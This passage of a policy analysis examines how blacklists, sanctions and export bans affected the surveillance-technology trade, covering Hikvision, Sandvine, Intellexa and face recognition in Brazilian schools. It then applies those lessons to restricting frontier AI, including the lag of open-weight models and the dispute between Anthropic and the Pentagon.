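The rule on older models has a different gap. The Covered List restricts Hikvision and Dahua equipment only for purposes such as public safety and the security of government buildings. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), the June notice that stopped imports of older models for those purposes, therefore still allows imports for other uses. A shop can legally buy such a camera, whether or not it has been relabelled.

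Hikvision disputes the FCC's power to restrict models it has already approved. At a hearing in October 2026, the D.C. Circuit judges did not seem persuaded, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. In an earlier case involving Hikvision and Dahua, the same court upheld most of the FCC's 2022 rules in 2024 but rejected the agency's definition of critical infrastructure as too broad. The FCC did not adopt a narrower definition until July 2026.

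### How many relabelled cameras there are

Nobody has a reliable count of relabelled equipment, and in July 2026 the FCC was still asking the industry how much it produced for the American market. The FCC has proposed that applicants name every company that helped to produce a device and list the device's components. It estimates that listing the hardware could cost up to $10,000 per product. Such lists would make a count possible, but a company willing to hide the real maker could also submit a false list.

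Sales under the original brand had not ended by then either. Three firms that objected to the ban on older models told the FCC that they held Hikvision inventory worth $28,000, $200,000 and $500,000. These firms had a reason to come forward, so their figures are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

The missing figure affects the estimate of Hikvision's displacement, which assumed that its American sales had fallen to zero by 2025. If 1 billion yuan of its 34.3 billion in foreign sales that year instead came from cameras sold in the United States, mostly under other brands, sales in other foreign countries would be 33.3 billion yuan. Those sales would exceed the no-ban forecast, based on 16% yearly growth, by 0.2 billion instead of 1.2 billion. The lost American sales would shrink from 7.0 to 6.0 billion, and the displacement rate would fall from 17% to about 3%.

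## Controls that follow the product abroad

The rules on relabelled cameras protect buyers in the United States but not people elsewhere who live under the same cameras. To affect sales in other countries, a government can blacklist a vendor for what its customers do or ban the export altogether. The buyer's own government can also ban the product's use. Blacklisting led one company, Sandvine, to announce its withdrawal from 56 countries. It had less effect on spyware makers, and in Pakistan a Chinese company had replaced Sandvine before the blacklisting began.

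### Sandvine's withdrawal

Sandvine, from Waterloo in Canada, sells deep packet inspection equipment to large internet providers, most of which use it to manage congestion and stop attacks. The same equipment can block websites or tamper with unencrypted pages in transit. In 2023 the Citizen Lab reported that someone had used it this way in Egypt against Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president. When Eltantawy opened certain unencrypted websites, equipment matching Sandvine's redirected his phone to a site that tried to install Predator, Intellexa's spyware.

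The United States put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024, which restricted its access to American suppliers. This is a serious threat to a maker of network equipment, which can hardly operate without American processors and software.

In September 2024 the company, now called AppLogic Networks, announced that it had left 32 countries and would leave 24 more. It would stop serving Egyptian government customers on 31 March 2025 and all other customers in the 24 countries by the end of 2025. It had decided to leave every country classed as non-democratic in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, along with others where it thought the threat to digital rights was too high. New investors had replaced the owners over the summer. The chief executive would step down, and the company would give 1% of future profits to organisations that defend internet freedom. It also admitted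 that customers had misused its products and that its earlier responses had been insufficient.

American officials took Sandvine off the Entity List on 21 October 2024, eight months after adding it. The departments involved can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) presents the case as a clear example of using the list to change how companies behave.

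The evidence that the listing caused the reforms is unusually direct. Sandvine hired the American law firm Paul, Weiss in response to the listing, to identify changes and argue its case to officials, according to the firm's notice *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*. But the listing can't have caused every exit. Sandvine had cancelled its business in Belarus in 2020, after reports that the government had used its equipment to block websites during an election, and it left Pakistan in 2023. If the 32 countries include those two, the company got credit for decisions it had made before the listing. Sandvine named only Egypt and gave no revenue by country, so it may have sold very little in some of the 56.

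The promised exits are also hard to check. When the United States removed Sandvine from the list, the company had yet to leave 24 countries, and in some it had more than a year left to do so. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms as an effect of sanctions but warned against delisting companies too early. After the final deadline, Access Now's *From Sandvine To AppLogic Networks* complained that the company had not shown that it had completely left Egypt, explained what would happen to the equipment still there, or compensated anyone harmed by it. American officials had promised to monitor the commitments, but they gave up their best means of enforcing them when they delisted the company.

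### Spyware firms on American lists

Besides the Entity List, the United States has used Treasury sanctions against surveillance vendors. These go further because they freeze the person's or company's U.S. assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks usually avoid sanctioned people too.

| Date | Whom the United States targeted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | NSO and Candiru | Entity List |
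| July 2023 | Four Intellexa and Cytrox companies | Entity List |
| February 2024 | Sandvine | Entity List, until October 2024 |
| March 2024 | Tal Dilian, Sara Hamou and five companies | Treasury sanctions |
| September 2024 | Five more people and one company linked to Intellexa | Treasury sanctions |
| December 2025 | Hamou and two of the five people added in September 2024 | Sanctions lifted |

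NSO had less room to reform than Sandvine. Sandvine could give up its authoritarian customers and still have a viable business, because internet providers in countries like Canada and Japan have ordinary reasons to buy traffic management. NSO sells phone hacking to governments, and its product would be just as intrusive if it sold only to democracies. NSO lobbied to get off the US list, but it was still there almost four years later, in October 2025, when it confirmed that American investors had bought it.

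Sanctions disrupted Intellexa's business for a time. Recorded Future, a security company that tracks the servers behind Predator, saw activity fall after the first sanctions in March 2024, then found new servers within months. Intellexa had few American customers to lose and already operated through a chain of companies in several countries. Sanctioning named people was sensible because sanctions on Dilian would still apply to him if he set up another company.

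The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz on 30 December 2025 but kept Dilian and the companies on the list. An American official said the three had asked for a review and had shown that they were separating themselves from Intellexa. Lifting sanctions on people who leave makes sense, because sanctions that nobody can escape give people no reason to change. But the Treasury did not publish its evidence, so nobody outside the government can judge whether the three had left, whereas outsiders could compare Sandvine's conduct with the list of commitments it published.

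### Torture equipment and pesticides

An export ban applies from the first sale, whereas a blacklist punishes a company after someone has exposed the harm. European governments already have two export bans of the kind the European Parliament wanted to add to the AI Act.

The first is the EU regulation on goods used for torture and execution, which has applied since 2006 and was reissued in 2019. It sorts goods into lists, each with its own rules. The last column below shows how the same scheme might apply to surveillance products.

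| Type of goods | Examples | Rule | Possible surveillance equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practical use except torture or execution | Gallows, electric chairs, electric shock belts | Export banned | Tools that scrape faces indiscriminately |
| Lawful uses, but also usable for torture | Hand-held shock weapons, some pepper sprays | Licence for each export | Live face matching |
| Lawful uses, but also usable for execution | Certain anaesthetics | Licence, with a general permit for many countries that have abolished the death penalty | Live face matching for countries where a court must approve each use |

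The regulation avoids a weakness of the EU's catch-all for cyber-surveillance items, which depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer. The ban on shock belts depends only on what the product is, so an exporter can't escape it by saying that it trusted the customer. Goods with lawful uses always need a licence, and officials judge the risk. Live face matching could go on a list like that without proof that it was "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Since 2017 the rules have also covered brokering, training and advertising at trade fairs. Such rules would matter a great deal for software, which needs updates and support long after the first delivery.

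The second ban is a 2018 French law that forbids companies in France to produce, store or distribute pesticides containing substances the EU has refused to approve on health or environmental grounds, even for export. The pesticide industry challenged it as a violation of the freedom to do business, pointing out that other countries still allowed the products. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in January 2020. It accepted that lawmakers may consider the harm French businesses do abroad, and that the ban kept French companies from taking part in that harm, even if the sale was legal in the buyer's country. The ban took effect in 2022.

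The pesticide law, however, covered only finished products. Companies could still export the pure active substances for someone else to mix abroad. The law also did not clearly cover substances whose EU approval had simply expired. The Swiss campaign group Public Eye counted more than 7,000 tonnes of banned pesticides that French authorities had cleared for export in the first nine months of 2022. A ban on surveillance exports would have the same problem with components. If it covered only complete "live identification systems", it would miss Herta and Innovatrics, which supply only the matching software.

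Several features of the two laws do not carry over to surveillance software. Customs officers can recognise a shock belt, and a chemist can test a drum of pesticide, but software leaves the country as a download. An inspector would need the contract, the licence keys or the vendor's update records to find out who received it. The harm of a banned pesticide comes largely from the chemical itself, whereas the same face-matching program can search for a kidnapped child or a government critic. A total export ban therefore suits only products that have no lawful use in Europe. For everything else, the regulation on torture goods is the better model, with a licence for every sale and easier terms for countries whose own law limits the police.

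### Paraná in court

Rules in the buying country apply to every supplier, which gives them an advantage over blacklists and export bans. When Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, ordered Paraná to stop taking attendance by face recognition, the state could not comply by replacing Innovatrics with a Chinese company.

The state's prosecutors had sued well before that. Privacy International's *Prosecution asks the government of Paraná to be condemned for facial recognition* dates the lawsuit to April 2025 and reports that the prosecutors want the practice stopped and 15 million reais in compensation. That is more than Celepar's contract with Valid was worth. According to Ramiro, the prosecutors argue that the forms parents signed mentioned school attendance but did not properly disclose that the school would record it using facial recognition on their children. The case was still undecided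 in August 2026.

The lawsuit was filed almost a year before the March 2026 press reports that Ramiro credits with prompting it. In its technical note, the regulator (ANPD) traces its investigation to a complaint it received in 2024, so the reports did not start that either. They may have sped up the order, which came five months later.

The note also shows why the investigation took so long. By September 2024 the state had failed to send documents the agency had requested. Its first answers, in February 2025, covered only some of the questions, and the rest arrived in July after repeated reminders. The education department was asked whether a less intrusive method would work, and replied that face recognition was highly efficient. It kept pupils' biometric data for as long as they were enrolled, which could be fourteen years. It also suggested that the system could detect dangerous objects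 and risky behaviour, purposes parents had never heard about. Queiroz reports that obstructing the investigation is now one of the five groups of violations in the sanctions case.

Brazil's 2018 data protection law was enough to stop the system. Like the European one, it does not ban face recognition but requires that the use of sensitive data be necessary. But Brazil lacked a regulator that used the law. Schmidt and Coelho note that the agency issued its first sanctions only in 2023 and has imposed just a handful. Meanwhile, the technology spread. Privacy International's *InternetLab report reveals expansion of facial recognition in Brazillian schools* lists one state with face recognition in its schools in a 2023 survey and seven in 2025. Eight states did not answer the second survey, so the real number may be higher, and some of the increase could come from a change in which states replied.

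Four days after the press reports appeared, Ana Paula Lima, a member of Brazil's lower house, introduced Bill 1225-2026. As the Pulitzer Center's *AI Fellow's Probe Into European Facial Recognition in Brazilian Schools* (2026) describes it, the bill would:

- forbid schools to use face recognition as the only or main way of taking attendance
- require consent on a form separate from school enrolment
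- stop schools from linking the results automatically to welfare benefits
- give existing systems 180 days to comply

Ramiro adds that an attendance record made by face recognition would be invalid if there were no way to have it reviewed. The bill would also apply to private schools, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Brazilian Bill Targeting Facial Recognition in Schools Cites AI Fellow's Investigation* (2026).

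As written, the bill is in one way weaker than the order the ANPD issued under the old law. It would let a school keep face recognition as a secondary check, whereas Paraná had to stop using it for attendance entirely. The bill's main benefit would be faster enforcement. An inspector could see within a day that a school had no other way of taking attendance, while the ANPD took twenty months to establish that Paraná's system was unnecessary. But the same understaffed or hesitant regulator would enforce the bill jointly with the education ministry, so passing it would not by itself solve the enforcement problem.

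Other lawmakers want the opposite. Three weeks after the order, Carmelo Bolsonaro, a deputy in the northeastern state of Ceará, proposed in *Projeto de Lei* (2026) that all state schools there use face recognition to record attendance and notify parents automatically. A federal bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023), would set general rules for public bodies' use of face recognition. It reached the Senate from the lower house in early September 2026.

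Rules like these protect people only where a regulator or court can overrule the government that bought the system. Pupils in Paraná had the support of a regulator and a prosecutor. Egyptians whose government uses Sandvine's equipment can't expect the same, so blacklists and export bans remain important despite their weaknesses.

### Who replaces a supplier that leaves

Opponents of export restrictions usually argue that the buyer will go to another supplier, probably in China. Few cases of a supplier leaving a market have been documented, which makes this hard to test. I have included one case from outside surveillance because its effects are much easier to count.

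| Buyer | Supplier that left | Replacement | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, national firewall | Sandvine, 2023 | Geedge, from China | The same year |
| Belarus, website blocking | Sandvine, 2020 | None documented | Unknown |
| Egypt, website blocking | Sandvine, due to finish in 2025 | None documented | Unknown |
| Governments dropped from Israel's list, spyware | Israeli firms, from late 2021 | Intellexa, in some cases | Within about five months, unless the contracts were older |
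| American prisons, execution drugs | Hospira and Lundbeck, 2011 | Specialist pharmacies, other drugs, nitrogen gas | From a few months to over a decade |

Pakistan is the best evidence for the objection. Using trade data from 2017, Amnesty International found that Sandvine had shipped to at least three Pakistani companies that had worked for the government. Sandvine's departure left no lasting gap because Geedge, a Chinese company, supplied a more advanced replacement. But Pakistan is the only one of Geedge's four identified government customers known to have been replacing a Western supplier. Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar were buying capabilities they had lacked, so Western restraint does not explain most of Geedge's known foreign business.

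The execution drugs show that substitutes can take a long time to appear and work badly. Hospira, an American company, gave up making one anaesthetic in January 2011 after Italy, where it planned to produce the drug, demanded a guarantee that prisons would not get it. Lundbeck, a Danish company, blocked sales of another to prisons that July. The EU added both drugs to its torture regulation only that December, when the supply was already shrinking. Some states switched to a sedative that led to botched executions, and Alabama first used nitrogen in 2024. Executions in the United States fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, although courts and juries had also turned against the death penalty. By 2025 the number was above 40 again.

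Even an imperfect restriction can prevent some harm. Suppose a government wants a surveillance system for ten years, and blocking the sale delays it by one year and leaves it with a substitute that is 80% as effective. This prevents all the surveillance in the first year and a fifth of it in the other nine, the equivalent of 2.8 years of surveillance. If the substitute arrives at once and works 20% better than the blocked system, as might happen with a newer Chinese product, blocking the sale adds the equivalent of two years of surveillance. A buyer might also settle for a smaller system if the substitute costs more, but Chinese vendors often charge less than Western ones and can arrange loans.

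Replacements also depend on other suppliers. Amnesty International traced components of Pakistan's new firewall to the United States and France. If those governments had controlled the components, Geedge would have had to redesign the system or find other sources, which might have delayed the firewall.

For years, Sandvine could act against customers who broke its licence terms, but the company, now called AppLogic Networks, concedes that such steps were not enough. Its experience weakens the argument some people make that a Western vendor should stay because it can at least restrain its customers, while a Chinese replacement won't try.

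A government can also refuse to take part in abuse regardless of what other suppliers do. France's Constitutional Council accepted this reasoning for pesticides. It justifies a ban even if every buyer finds a substitute, but in that case the government can't claim to have protected anyone. It also requires a departing vendor to leave no usable equipment. In Pakistan, Geedge apparently built its system partly on hardware that Sandvine had left behind.

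## What this implies for restrictions on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. A government could restrict what people use these models for, who may buy them, or whether companies may train them at all. Each proposal faces the same objection as controls on cameras and spyware did, that developers will leave or buyers will go to someone else. In the surveillance trade, few sellers moved because of a restriction, but some buyers replaced a lost supplier within months. Frontier AI differs from that trade in five ways, which affect sellers and buyers differently.

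| | Surveillance products | Frontier AI | Effect on displacement | Effect on substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must move | A few researchers and a new legal entity | Researchers, model files and huge data centres | Lowers it | Little |
| How customers get the product | Usually installed on their premises | Mostly served over the internet, though anyone can download some models | Raises it, because a seller can reach new customers without moving | Lowers it for served models, raises it for downloaded ones |
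| Suppliers close behind | Many for cameras, fewer for spyware | A few leaders, with downloadable models some months behind | Lowers it, because competitors take the sales | Raises it |
| Who buys | Often governments, and for spyware almost only governments | Mostly companies and the public | Lowers it, because losing one government rarely threatens the business | Raises it for governments that can afford to run their own models |
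| What the rule binds | Use, purchase, sale or export | Possibly development too | Lowers it for a use ban, raises it for a development ban | Raises it if the rule leaves other developers free |

### What a developer would have to move

A spyware team can start again abroad with a handful of researchers, as some did in Barcelona, but training a frontier model takes data centres full of specialised chips. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, Epoch AI, reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, also seems to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that left the United States would have to compete with other companies for computing power in its new country, and Washington could refuse to license chip exports there.

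The finished model is far easier to move. It consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model still requires expensive chips, but far fewer than training it did. Somebody who has a copy of the weights can therefore easily escape a ban on running the model by moving abroad, while escaping a ban on training that way is difficult.

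A developer may also replace lost sales without moving. Suppose it has enough chips to serve 100 customers, and another 20 customers abroad are on a waiting list. If a rule takes away ten customers at home, the developer can serve ten from the waiting list instead, and if they pay the same, the displacement rate is 100%. But if the rule ended ten police contracts and the new customers are banks, all of the lost revenue has been replaced abroad without any surveillance moving there.

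The clearest example of an AI company that moved is Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. It moved to Singapore in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026) reports that Chinese and American firms can both compete for regional business in Singapore, while some leading US AI tools are unavailable in Hong Kong. A company that builds on other firms' models has good reason to go where it can buy them. If Manus moved for that reason, a restriction did cause a firm to relocate, though start-ups also go to Singapore for investors and customers.

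China still had power over Manus after the company moved. When Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, the Chinese government ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. From the beginning of June 2026, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems. In July, The Business Times' *Tencent in talks to become Singapore-based AI startup Manus' largest shareholder* (2026) reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent and Manus's original investors planned to buy it back for at least $2 billion. In early December, Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) described Manus as quietly reorganising in Singapore. Moving abroad protects a firm only if its old government is unwilling to pursue it. Israel let Tal Dilian sell spyware from Cyprus for years, whereas China intervened in the sale of a company that had already left.

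Manus is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would do, because an agent company can relocate without moving large data centres. None of the leading American developers is known to have gone abroad to escape a rule. However, *The returnees* (Liu 2026) reports that a growing number of researchers are going back to China. A strict American rule might speed this up, but since researchers are already returning, counting those who return after the rule would not show how many left because of it. Counts of camera exports after a ban have the same problem.

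### Products that stay with the seller

Pakistan kept Sandvine's hardware when the company left, but customers of a closed frontier model have nothing to keep, because they can use it only through an interface the developer controls. The developer can monitor what they do, refuse requests or close their accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that developers permanently lose these options when they release an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are published. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring.

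Anthropic used that control when it released its newest model on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This resembles export licensing, except that the seller decides who gets access and can revoke it later. It has the same weakness as the EU's catch-all control, because the seller loses money whenever it turns a customer down.

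The two-version release does little to prevent surveillance. An official who wants to compile files on government critics from travel and phone records probably needs no special help with hacking or biology. Anthropic has to rely on its terms of use and on noticing the misuse to stop that kind of customer.

Developers sometimes detect people using their models to help build surveillance tools. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes accounts, probably operated from China, that OpenAI banned after their users asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests. The tool itself probably ran on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models, so OpenAI could not disable it by banning the accounts. OpenAI's October 2025 report described another banned user, who had wanted help planning a system to check Uyghurs'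 travel bookings against police records. Such reports come from the developers themselves and cannot show how many similar users went undetected.

Anthropic has also cut off whole groups of customers. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, estimates that refusing firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. Estimates of what a restriction cost a seller are rare, but this one comes from a company arguing for its own patriotism. Many of those firms could presumably turn to Chinese models, so the refusal may have hurt Anthropic more than it hurt them.

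### How long the buyer has to wait

A refusal matters only until another model can do the same job. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a major open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and the open-weight model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models in early December, came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

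Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates since 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed OpenAI model from December 2025.

| Measured by | Date | Open-weight model and type of test | Lag |
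|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Leading models, overall | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Leading models, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
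| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 64 days at release |

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on the index that Raschka used, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Buyers cannot purchase those models, so they don't affect substitution, but they would matter to a government that wanted to limit training.

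For a buyer who has to wait for a substitute, the delay is roughly:

delay = date a substitute is good enough − date the buyer would have had the restricted model + extra time to set up the substitute

Suppose a security service wants software that can combine phone, travel and purchase records into a profile of each citizen. A closed model first becomes good enough on 1 January, but its developer refuses to supply it. Open-weight models are four months behind, so one reaches the same level on 1 May. The refusal delays the service by four months if both models take equally long to set up, or by five if running its own model takes the service a month longer than opening an account.

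The actual release dates give a shorter wait for Fable 5.1. A buyer refused access at its release on 1 September 2026 could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same overall score, from 4 November. In early December, that buyer would still have lacked Fable 5.2, the leading closed model at the time. A permanent refusal therefore keeps the buyer about as far behind the leading closed models as the substitutes are, as long as the substitutes' lag stays the same.

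The delay is shorter if the buyer asks later or needs a less capable model. A service that first asked for the model in April would wait only one more month for the substitute, and one whose task last year's open-weight models could already handle would hardly wait at all. Those models could probably handle most surveillance work, since matching faces, transcribing calls and sorting records do not require the best model. The tool OpenAI found in early 2025 apparently ran on Llama.

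The value of a delay depends on what people can do with the time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which cyber defenders can prepare. If a software company fixes a flaw during those four months and its customers install the update, attackers who later get a capable model can't use that flaw against them. People under surveillance have no similar way to use the delay to protect themselves. If the security service in the example runs its system for five years, a four-month delay spares citizens about 7% of the surveillance.

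Defenders can have too little time to deliver a security fix before someone uses it to build an attack. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so withholding a better closed model would not have prevented those attacks.

The lag also varies over time. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, closing the average gap of eight points that Epoch measured in May would take almost seven months. Epoch put the lag at only four months, which suggests that the leading models had recently been improving by more than 14 points a year.

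Restrictions may themselves lengthen the lag. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training its own models on their answers. If substitutes are partly copies, cutting off access to the original also slows the people building them. The Decoder considers the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 consistent with the accusation, but Moonshot could also have had less suitable training data.

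### Who supplied the Pentagon instead

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly a government can replace a frontier supplier. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) valued Anthropic's contract, signed in summer 2025, at up to $200 million. According to *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026), Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems in February 2026, where it ran through a partnership with the data company Palantir. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were available only on unclassified systems.

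Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to allow any lawful use. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objected that the law lags behind the technology. American agencies may buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The dispute over surveillance was therefore largely about practices that might be legal.

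| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | OpenAI announces an agreement for classified systems |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
| 1 May | Further companies have agreed to supply classified systems |
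| 25 September | An appeals court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes most of these dates from the court's opinion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump also ordered the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In May, IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment* counted seven new suppliers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, while Live in the Future lists eight, including Oracle.

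The Pentagon found a substitute for Claude on paper in a day, but the actual change took longer. Before the break, an official had told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. The 180 days allowed for removing Claude are a better guide to how long the department thought it needed.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon obtained the use Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes" but lists mass domestic surveillance as a red line. The agreement's first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After many critics called this wording vague (The Intercept, 2026), OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. The new ban covers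 Amodei's main example. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a new agreement.

The word "intentionally" in the new text still leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as a by-product of something else, and outsiders cannot inspect use on a classified network. But OpenAI runs the model from its own cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff, so it can check how the model is used in a way that Herta cannot in an Indian station. If these safeguards work, the Pentagon changed suppliers but kept most of the restriction. Geedge's customers in Pakistan faced no comparable limit. OpenAI claims its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified systems, including Anthropic's, but it made this claim just after winning the work, while defending itself against critics.

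Frontier AI has so few suppliers that a joint refusal was conceivable, whereas nobody could organise one among all the world's camera makers. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) reports that hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic. If both companies had done so, the Pentagon would have had few comparable models left to choose from. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, although it opposed the supply-chain label and asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer.

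The case shows no sign of displacement. Anthropic did not relocate or try to sell the refused use to another government. It offered to keep serving the department on its terms, and to help with the handover if the department declined.

The Pentagon responded with a procurement ban, the same kind of rule Congress had used against Hikvision, but against an American company that had limited what its customer could do. The ban also made remote service, which had been an advantage for the seller, a liability. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A government that takes this view has a reason to prefer models it can hold and run itself, which would leave developers with less control over how it uses them.

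The legal dispute over the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic is still open. An appeals court upheld the label, but one judge dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

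Anthropic kept some bargaining power because it had products that others could not match. IBTimes UK reports that the White House reopened talks after the company announced major technical advances, and that the Pentagon's technology chief treated Claude Mythos as a separate matter while the company was still excluded. A buyer may have no substitute for a new frontier capability, even if it has seven replacements for everyday work.

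### Rules on use, sale and development

A ban on one use of AI gives developers little reason to leave the country. If a law stopped American agencies from using AI for mass surveillance of citizens, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose only a small part of their business. Like the EU's ban on live face matching, the law would not stop them from selling the same service to foreign agencies unless it also covered exports. Existing export controls are hard to apply to remote service because the weights stay on a server at home while a customer abroad sends questions and receives answers. Legislators would have to say explicitly that remote access counts as an export.

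In the surveillance record, governments never forbade a company to improve its software, so a ban on AI development would be a different kind of restriction. It would give developers the strongest reason to move abroad, because they could no longer keep up with foreign competitors from home. Their need for data centres would make moving difficult, and a government that controlled chip exports could make it harder.

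A pause in training would also change the delay calculation. Suppose the leading developers stop training for twelve months while a follower four months behind continues at the leaders' previous pace. The follower catches up after four months and is eight months ahead by the end of the year. A refusal to sell leaves the leaders in front, but they can lose their lead if a pause binds only them. The example assumes that the follower can progress without copying the leaders' models or buying restricted chips. If it can't, the pause slows it too.

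American practice already leaves a gap of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones so far. Starting with the strongest models is sensible, since they can do the most harm. But if a review comes too late, developers can still withdraw a closed model, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

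### Does restraint hand the field to others?

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

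The argument that a rival could do the same work is a strong one for allowing research into weaknesses. If a rival can find a weakness, defenders need to find it first, and stopping their research leaves everyone exposed. The argument is much weaker as a defence of selling surveillance, because selling a system for tracking dissidents does not protect them from the next supplier.

The commercial version of the argument has better support. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's frontier-model strategy may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They are also cheap. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per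 task at advertised prices, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Low prices also make it harder to tell whether a restriction caused users to switch models, because some customers will leave closed models just to save money. If a government restricts a closed model and its users turn to DeepSeek, the restriction caused the switch only for those who would otherwise have stayed.

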